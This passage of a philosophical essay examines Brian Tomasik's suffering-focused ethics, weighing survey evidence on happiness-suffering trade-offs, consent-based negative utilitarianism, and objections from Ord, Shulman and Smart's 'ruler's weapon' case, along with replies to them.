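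A smaller case in his later essay on Reducing Suffering deals with this problem better. Tomasik thinks it would be wrong to give Bob a mild headache for a minute so that Alice can enjoy an extra ice-cream cone she doesn't crave. He doesn't think it would be wrong to give Bob the same headache to spare Alice two minutes of one. Both choices involve actively harming Bob, so a rule against harming people can't explain the difference. The difference is that Alice gains pleasure in one case and avoids pain in the other. (The amounts may not match, since two minutes of headache could be a bigger matter than an ice cream.)

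### How common is the intuition?

Ten months after publishing the button case, Tomasik surveyed 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online tasks for pay. He paid them a dollar each and discarded one incomplete response, as he reports in Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*. He asked whether they would accept one minute of being burned in exchange for extra years of happy, youthful life. Almost half said they would refuse no matter how many years they got. Tomasik was surprised that so many people shared his aversion.

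He also cautions that some respondents may have distrusted the genie making the offer or assumed that their injuries would last. The highest range on the list ran from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion, which may have influenced people's answers, and some people may not want a longer life at all. The question also doesn't distinguish people who give suffering priority over happiness from those who could refuse simply because they can't imagine any happiness as strong as that pain.

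*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman that was closer to the button. Pressing their button gave one person a minute of intense pain. In one version it also gave another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the other it gave ten people a minute each. All 14 participants refused to press it. When asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody in the first version named less than 800 minutes, and all but one in the second said no number of people would be enough. These answers do support the stronger claim that no amount of happiness would be enough, but they come from only 14 people.

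Caviola and colleagues ran larger studies with American participants recruited online. They described a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. The average answers for populations were:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
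|---|---|---|---|
| As if falling in love | As if being tortured | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy, explicitly equal in intensity | Mildly unhappy, explicitly equal in intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

The first row comes from a study of 474 people. Some of them were asked instead what share of a single life must be happy, and they gave almost the same figure. The next four rows come from a study of 356 people, and the last row comes from a study of 278. In that last study, the researchers told participants that people in the imagined world would consider an hour of the happiness and an hour of the suffering, taken together, exactly neutral. Participants still wanted more happiness than suffering on average, so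 differences in how strong the two seemed can't fully explain the results. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would.

In Tomasik's two-to-one case, about 67% of the minds are happy. The average participant would therefore reject such a world when comparing torture with falling in love, but accept it when the experiences are mild and equally intense. None of these studies tests his case, in which the experiences are both extreme and equally intense.

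The averages are also unreliable as precise moral weights. In the study of 356 people, the scale ran from −100 for the worst suffering to +100 for the greatest bliss, with very mild happiness at +1. If participants took "mildly happy" to mean +1, a classical utilitarian would want more than 100 mildly happy people for each extremely unhappy one, but the average participant wanted fewer than five. People seem to give suffering more weight without multiplying the numbers. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, when Caviola's team asked people whether they would press a button to *create* a new world, they wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

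### Is a happy life worth creating?

If nobody presses the button, two blissful minds never exist. Tomasik sees no harm in that, because people who never exist aren't sad about it. Giving pleasure to existing people can prevent suffering, since they often crave it and suffer without it, but nobody in the empty room has such a craving.

One could reply that the blissful minds would be glad to have been created. Tomasik answers that agents who cared only about paperclips would be glad if we filled the universe with paperclips, and he doesn't find that urgent either. He sees no morally relevant difference between the two desires apart from the "ideological prejudices" of whoever is judging them, himself included.

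Someone who thinks happy lives are worth creating can answer that a happy life feels good to the person living it, whereas a paperclip feels nothing. Tomasik grants that happiness feels different from a desire for paperclips and may work differently in the brain. But he thinks of happiness mainly as a motivation to stay in one's present state, and so as one of many motivations an agent could have. A person who values pleasure for how it feels will not accept that description.

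The argument about nonexistence has a gap as well. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"*, holds that any argument for the badness of creating a miserable life also supports the goodness of creating a happy one. If not creating a happy person is no loss because nobody exists to miss the bliss, then not creating a tortured person seems to be no gain, because nobody exists to be relieved. The *Critique* answers that suffering is bad wherever it exists, while missing pleasure is a problem only if some existing being is deprived of it. This is consistent, but it comes close to restating the asymmetry. A defender of happy lives can still claim that a world with such a life contains something good that a world without it lacks, even if nobody is deprived.

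Most people seem to agree with that defender. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), the average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The two averages are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. A follow-up with 369 people found the same symmetry for an empty world and a world of ten billion. The researchers had expected suffering to count for more. They suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from how they judge a population as a whole.

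Tomasik has moved somewhat towards the majority view. In a later addition to his essay, he says he sometimes feels it would be "cool" to create new minds with wonderful experiences, and great if there were no risk. He still doesn't find it urgent, because the universe will be fine without those experiences, "whereas someone enduring torment is not fine."

### Is the intuition only a bias?

Shulman's account of why pains are so strong also provides an objection to Tomasik's view. If evolution gave humans much stronger pains than pleasures, then human intuitions about how the two compare are based on strong pains and much weaker pleasures. Shulman told Tomasik that a fully informed version of Tomasik, who had experienced both extremes, would probably be less suffering-focused.

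Tomasik accepts that evolution very likely shaped his intuition. If he had grown up in a world where the worst pains were moderate and five seconds of the best pleasure outweighed a lifetime of pain, he might well have cared more about pleasure. But he denies that this gives him a reason to change his view. In his later essay, he compares his intuition with the value people place on variety. Boredom helped our ancestors to explore and to eat a range of foods, and this may be why many people would hate to see the universe filled with copies of one perfectly blissful experience. Few of them stop valuing variety when they hear this explanation. Someone who does stop, and wants only to maximise pleasure, still holds a value that came from evolution.

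This shows that an evolutionary origin alone doesn't discredit a value. But it doesn't fully answer Shulman, who also objects that Tomasik hasn't experienced one side of the comparison. People who prefer variety have experienced both variety and monotony, but Tomasik has never felt what he calls "superhappiness", pleasure far beyond what people normally feel and perhaps as intense as the pain of torture.

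He admits that feeling it would probably make him value happiness more, perhaps a lot more. But he doubts that he would be learning something. If happiness is a motivation to stay in one's current state, then extreme happiness would give him an extremely strong motivation, and some of it might remain afterwards. An experience of intense patriotism might make him more patriotic in the same way. He compares superhappiness to a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people, which Gandhi would refuse because of what he values now. (Tomasik says he would also turn down a million years of superhappiness if the price were one hour of equally extreme suffering.)

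The dispute therefore depends on whether knowing how an experience feels counts as information. Tomasik welcomes better facts, such as how many wild animals exist, and rejects brainwashing. He places new experiences in between because they both teach us things and change our motivations, and he doubts that anyone could cleanly separate the two effects in a brain. His doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to the change in his own values in 2006. If experiencing extreme happiness might corrupt a person's values, so might dwelling on extreme suffering. Tomasik can reply that he endorses his current values, but a person who had experienced superhappiness could say the same.

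Vinding takes a different approach in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*. He grants that an animal probably loses more by dying than it gains from any single success. But he asks why we should assume that pleasure can make up for suffering, even if the two could be equally intense. Unlike Tomasik, he doubts that pleasure is a positive counterpart to suffering. On the view he favours, no state is better than a completely undisturbed one, so more intense pleasure wouldn't improve on it.

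He also argues that inexperience can make people underestimate suffering as well as happiness, since few have felt the worst suffering. Some people who report intense bliss still reject the symmetry, including the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has described a range of meditative and drug-induced states. These examples are evidence against Shulman's prediction, but a few chosen cases can't show what most people would conclude. Vinding adds that evolution may also have biased us in favour of symmetry by giving us a powerful drive to live, which makes us want to believe that life's pleasures are worth its pains. Nobody has measured either bias, so these arguments weaken the objection without showing which way human intuitions lean overall.

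### Why describe agony at all?

Tomasik calls the button "a kind of shibboleth", a test that shows which intuitions a person has. As a moral anti-realist, he doesn't use it to prove anyone wrong. It may unsettle a classical utilitarian who finds that she wouldn't press it, but it gives readers who would press it without hesitation no reason to change their mind.

Tomasik can still try to change what such a reader feels. He opens his 2015 essay with a real method of killing and links to images of it, and "On the Seriousness of Suffering" also uses vivid accounts of agony. One reason is that he often can't recall how awful his own worst suffering felt once it is over, which he calls an empathy gap. Someone who weighs torture against bliss while comfortable may imagine neither vividly, and a detailed account can help them imagine the torture.

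A vivid account of extreme suffering may lead a reader to think that happiness cannot make up for it, but a sufficiently vivid account of joy might pull them the other way. Tomasik notices a similar effect in himself when he is in a good mood, which makes him somewhat more inclined to think that enough happiness can outweigh moderate suffering.

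## Does the view override what people want for their own lives?

Tomasik's comparison of torture and joy shifts a little with his mood, so it matters whose comparison should count. Toby Ord thinks it should be the comparison made by the person who has the experiences. In an objection Tomasik quotes, Ord says that people who treat suffering as more urgent than the sufferer does are substituting their own tastes for the sufferer's. It would be like Ord saying that mushrooms are bad for other people because he doesn't like them. By "tastes" he means how much people enjoy or suffer from something, not what they expect before they try it.

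### Five units of suffering for ten of happiness

Ord considers his "worse-for-everyone argument" the main case against negative utilitarianism. People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on the person's own wellbeing. Everyone would gain 5 units overall. But a negative-leaning utilitarian who gives suffering ten times the weight scores the trade at 10 − 50 = −40 and forbids it. Any weight above 2 has the same result. A utilitarian who uses a weight of 1.5 would allow this trade but forbid exchanging 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness, because the suffering would count as 7.5.

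The argument depends on how we put happiness and suffering on one scale, and Ord can think of only two ways to do it. If a unit measures moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition, and negative-leaning utilitarianism (NLU) becomes classical utilitarianism. If a unit measures wellbeing, NLU will forbid some trades that make everyone better off.

Knutsson (2016) replies that suffering might harm a person more than happiness of the same magnitude benefits them. On this view, Ord's trade might not benefit anybody, so forbidding it wouldn't make anyone worse off. But the people in Ord's example *want* the trade, so this reply implies that they are wrong about their own lives. Magnus Vinding reverses the example in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. People might refuse to accept 5 units of intense suffering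 for 10 units of intense pleasure, and classical utilitarianism would then favour a trade they don't want.

Everyday examples also don't give Ord's argument enough support. For example, a negative utilitarian can recommend exercise because it prevents illness and restlessness. Knutsson gives a cleaner example, in which someone lets a medical company make them briefly ill and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is reasonable to call that trade unwise.

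Ord also objects that a threshold seems to require a sudden jump. Either one pain is infinitely worse than another that is almost as intense, or one more pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or there is some tiny improvement that no amount of extra happiness could provide. Knutsson answers that the value of happiness might level off. If all possible happiness is worth at most 1 million units, it can outweigh suffering that counts for 500,000 but never suffering that counts for 2 million. This avoids infinite badness, but extra happiness then eventually adds almost nothing, however many people enjoy it.

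### Alice, Bob and Bob a little later

In "Does Negative Utilitarianism Override Individual Preferences?" on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik first responds to the charge that negative utilitarianism (NU) overrides people's preferences by arguing that every view overrides someone's. Suppose the universe contains only Bob, who is glad to exist, and Alice, who wishes she had never been born. If the only options are that both exist or neither does, we must override one of their preferences. Tomasik sees no neutral way to measure Bob's gladness against Alice's misery, so other views could be said to give extra weight to Bob's preference just as NU could be said to give extra weight to Alice's.

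Tomasik then applies the same reasoning within a single life. Bob may be glad to exist now but later, in unbearable pain, wish that he didn't. These two person-moments have conflicting preferences, and Ord's advice to use Bob's own scale doesn't specify which one's scale to use.

Asking Bob when he is calm doesn't settle the matter, since he isn't in pain then. Someone who has been through torture knows more about it, but may have forgotten how bad it was. Tomasik concludes that "there is no impartial point from which to judge" such trades, and he sides with the person in the moment of agony.

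This shows that Ord's advice is incomplete, but not that every way of completing it is equally arbitrary. In the comments on *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"*, Carl Shulman says he puts more trust in choices that people make for themselves, under good conditions and after a lot of experience. He also gives extra attention to cases where people compare two experiences at nearly the same time, which limits the effect of impatience and forgetting. He points out that people knowingly accept labour pains and jobs with choking fumes.

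Tomasik's counterexample is a man who loves extreme sports and has an accident so painful that he wishes he had never been born. Months later the memory has faded, and he goes back to the sport. Tomasik argues that this choice shows how the man's brain adds up past experiences, but not that anything compensated the man who was in agony. He accepts that people can compare moderate pains and pleasures while staying in much the same state of mind. He and Shulman therefore disagree mostly about extreme suffering, where Shulman's method has the fewest good cases to use.

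### A veto for the person in pain

Tomasik proposes consent-based negative utilitarianism, which holds that happiness cannot outweigh suffering if the person enduring it would, at that moment, refuse to go on for any later reward. In the strict form of this view, a preference against existing, or against having some set of experiences, always overrides a preference in favour.

Suppose we could create 100 people, of whom 99 would be glad to exist and one would wish not to have existed. Under strict consent-based negative utilitarianism, it would be wrong to create them, because one of them would not have consented.

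In a second example, a man agrees to a ten-minute ordeal for a later reward. For nine and a half minutes he still thinks the reward is worth it. During the worst half-minute, agony and terror overwhelm him, and he wishes he had never agreed. Strict consent-based NU rejects the deal because he doesn't consent during that half-minute, even though he does during the other 19. Where every option involves suffering without consent, the view favours the one with fewer person-moments of it, or with less intense suffering.

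Tomasik also uses the proposal to answer Ord about thresholds. It sets the threshold at the point where a person in increasing pain would press a "Stop" button, as in his thought experiment about hot water. Happiness can outweigh the pain below that point. Tomasik says this threshold is not odd, because it comes from the person's own judgement.

But a person's choice can change without a jump in how bad the pain is. If you add flour to a kitchen balance a gram at a time, it eventually tips, though the last gram is no heavier than the others. Likewise, a small increase in pain may take a person from barely accepting it to barely refusing it. Tomasik still has to explain why such a small increase should put the suffering beyond compensation. The proposal also doesn't resolve the difficulty about the size of the reward, since the man in the ordeal might have continued for a bigger reward.

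The proposal does better against the worse-for-everyone argument because it permits Ord's trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, as long as everyone endorses the trade throughout, including while they suffer. Tomasik compares this to one person volunteering to suffer for another, and thinks the trade may even be good overall. He adds that the 10 units must be pure happiness, not relief from other suffering, and that any craving people would feel after missing out on it must amount to less than 5 units of suffering. This departs from plain NU, which counts the 5 units as a loss whatever anyone thinks of the trade.

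### Pinpricks, resets and fish

Consent is harder to obtain when the benefits go to someone else. Suppose a paradise for billions requires one pinprick to a stranger who gets nothing in return. The stranger has no selfish reason to agree, so it seems consent-based NU must reject the paradise. Tomasik suggests asking whether the stranger would consent if they were to live through all the world's pleasures and pains themselves. Most people would then presumably accept the pinprick but refuse a day of torture. He admits that some might still refuse the pinprick because they don't care about paradise, and that the idea of one brain having every creature's experiences "is not exactly coherent".

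Elliot Olds questions whether someone who accepts torture for a later reward, and then wants the torture to stop, is rejecting the deal. He imagines offering this person, during the torture, a choice between ceasing to exist and a "reset". The reset would return their brain to its state just before they accepted the deal, so they would escape the pain at once but make the same choice again. Olds suggests that anyone who prefers the reset still endorses the deal and only wants immediate relief.

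Tomasik expects that he would choose nonexistence, because he wouldn't want to go through the torture again. Treating the reset as consent has another problem. If the person always chose it at the same point, they would repeat the first part of the torture forever and never reach the reward, so choosing it might show only that they weren't thinking beyond the next moment.

Several of Tomasik's readers noticed that his reasoning also works in reverse. A woman might calmly judge that a brief, extreme pleasure isn't worth the long suffering that will follow, then change her mind during the pleasure and accept any amount of later suffering to make it continue. "Consent-based positive utilitarianism" endorses this trade because it defers to the person-moment experiencing the pleasure.

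Tomasik calls this view valid but counterintuitive, and says he rejects it only because his emotional intuitions favour the person in pain. His answer is consistent with his moral anti-realism, but it means consent isn't an independent argument for giving suffering priority. A rule that gives one person-moment a veto could just as well give it to one in extreme pleasure, and Tomasik chooses to give it to the one who is suffering.

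The proposal also requires beings that can judge whether their pain is worth it. An adult may think a pain is awful but still be glad to be alive. Tomasik suggests that a fish might merely think "This pain sucks." The same may be true of babies, and we can't ask babies or fish. He is inclined to treat an unqualified wish for pain to stop as a rejection of existence. In that case, consent-based NU and NU about felt suffering would have mostly the same implications for animals.

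Under the strict version, if a fish can't endorse its life while in pain, even a slight pain counts as a refusal, and no amount of pleasure in the fish's life can outweigh that pain. The threshold then no longer separates agony from mild pain for most of the animals Tomasik cares about.

The opposite case is a world of creatures in endless agony who still prefer to exist. Consent-based NU seems to imply that this world is acceptable, but Tomasik finds the case hard to decide. He suggests that part of each creature's brain probably objects, and that we might count this part as a separate agent that doesn't consent. But he acknowledges that every brain presumably contains some part that is upset at any given moment. If any such part could veto a life, the person's own endorsement would not count.

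### Up and down arrows

Tomasik thinks it very unlikely, if not impossible, that anyone endorses, at every moment of their life, having been born. Depression, pain or frustration makes most people briefly wish they didn't exist. Under strict consent-based negative utilitarianism, one such moment is enough to make a life bad overall, so almost no human life would be worth creating. Tomasik finds this too strict, especially when the moments are rare and come from a mood swing.

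He therefore describes a weaker version using arrows. Each moment when a person endorses their existence is an arrow pointing up, and each moment when they reject it is an arrow pointing down. The length of an arrow shows how strongly the person feels, so unbearable agony is an extremely long downward arrow. In this version, downward arrows count for much more than upward ones, but enough upward arrows can still make a life acceptable.

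For example, suppose that downward arrows count a hundred times as much as upward ones. A woman's upward arrows total 10,000 in length, and a few bad evenings add downward arrows totaling 20. Her life comes to 10,000 − 2,000 = +8,000, which is acceptable under the weak version. If she also suffers a horrific injury that adds a downward arrow of length 500, the total falls to 10,000 − 52,000 = −42,000.

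Tomasik's intuition is that a few brief suicidal feelings don't make an otherwise nice life bad, but that it is unfair for the rest of a life to impose prolonged, unbearable pain on the moments that endure it. He imagines those moments asking the happy ones, "How dare you?" He admits that the happy moments could ask the same question of anyone who would have prevented the person's birth.

The weak version is more plausible because it drops the veto. But a woman's upward arrows, if she had enough of them, could then outweigh the injury and even torture, which contradicts Tomasik's hell intuition. He also has no neutral way to choose the hundredfold weight or to compare the lengths of different people's arrows.

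### Shulman's charge

Shulman makes a more serious version of Ord's complaint. David Pearce has argued for NU by saying that no amount of good could offset the suffering of the Holocaust. Shulman replies that this leaves out most of the evil, because the death camps destroyed the lives of people who wanted to live. He argues that killing prisoners who would otherwise have escaped later would not help them, and would mean "choosing to be their enemy by only selectively attending to their concerns".

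In his essay on preferences, Tomasik agrees that negative utilitarianism (NU) is the enemy of any prisoner who remained glad, on balance, to exist. But he says it is no longer fair to call NU a prisoner's enemy if the prisoner at some point wished never to have been born, because that person has conflicting wishes and NU favors one of them. Under weak NU, the person may need to have rejected existence more strongly or more often before that wish takes priority.

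This answer is mainly about whether it would have been better for the person never to exist, whereas Shulman's example is about killing someone who wants to live. A prisoner's past despair is no reason to kill her, since her death wouldn't undo it. Only future suffering could count in favour of killing her, and she may want to live despite expecting it.

Tomasik is more candid in his reply to Shulman in the comments. Shulman had argued that people who want to help others for their own sakes have no reason to ignore minds that are passionately glad to exist. Tomasik said this was fair, and that he was fine with being less "altruistic" in that sense, because he opposes creating extra torture more strongly than he wants to be impartial. He added that he cares about the content of a preference as well as its strength. If 99% of individuals passionately wanted paperclips and 1% wanted to avoid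 suffering, he would mostly side with the 1%. So he doesn't claim to judge people's preferences neutrally, and his view will override some of those preferences.

### The ruler's weapon

The best-known objection to NU takes this to its limit. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and NU would make it the ruler's duty. Smart took it for granted that this would be wicked. He added that NU would count a painless murder as a benefit to the victim. (The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for his own view in 1955.)

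None of Tomasik's three types of NU clearly avoids overriding people's wish to live. Plain NU favors a painless end to the world despite that wish. The threshold view does too if the future contains any extreme suffering, as does NLU if future happiness doesn't outweigh future suffering by the very large ratio that Tomasik requires. Strict consent-based NU has the same implication, even though Tomasik designed it to respect preferences. A painless end would cause no agony, while a continuing world would surely contain someone who wished not to exist, and that person's wish would override everyone else's wish to live.

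Knutsson answers that classical utilitarianism has a parallel problem. Suppose ten billion people live in a paradise without suffering, each with 100 units of happiness, and someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with ten billion people who have 101 units each. The total would rise by ten billion units, so classical utilitarianism favours the killing. Plain NU gives no reason to do this, because there is no suffering to prevent. Knutsson also finds killing to prevent something terrible less objectionable than killing to add happiness.

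His comparison weakens the objection when a classical utilitarian makes it. Ord, who is very sympathetic to utilitarianism, needs to explain why the replacement case is less damaging. But someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can reject both classical and negative utilitarianism.

Tomasik argues for cooperating with people who hold other values. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, he uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Most real dealings are repeated, so a group that takes advantage of another now can expect worse treatment later. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, adds that groups with different values may each expect to do better from a deal than from a winner-takes-all fight. If suffering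 reducers had a 1% chance of winning such a fight and preventing all future suffering, a deal certain to prevent 5% of it would be five times as good in expectation.

These are also reasons against violence, which would destroy the trust such deals need. Knutsson mentions another practical reason from Tomasik's work, which is that if only humans died out, there would be room for more suffering wild animals and nobody left to help them.

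Tomasik says on Reducing Suffering that after making a solemn promise or entering a trusting relationship, a person should roughly follow the rule that the ends don't justify the means. This kind of honesty feels to him like a "pure" moral value, although he also thinks that people who regularly betray trust lose the benefits of it. More generally, he sees good practical reasons for utilitarians to act as if some acts were simply wrong. But Reducing Suffering's *I'm Not Speciesist; I'm Just Utilitarian* warns that many of these reasons apply only within human society.

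This is a strong answer to Smart in practice, because real people who considered violence would face uncertainty, resistance and lasting damage to everything else they cared about. But it doesn't answer him in principle, because his ruler's weapon is certain to work and leaves nobody to retaliate or lose trust. Smart made much the same point when criticising the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to minimise avoidable suffering. Popper also opposed tyranny, but Smart thought the reason to oppose it was that it leads to misery in the long run, which doesn't apply if nobody is left to suffer.

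Tomasik's feeling about promises could in principle rule out using the weapon, but only for a ruler who had promised to protect the people or had earned their trust. Vinding points out that someone can prioritize reducing suffering and also hold other values that forbid destroying the world. A rule against killing people who want to live would forbid any ruler from using the weapon, but anyone who adopts that rule for its own sake is no longer purely a utilitarian.
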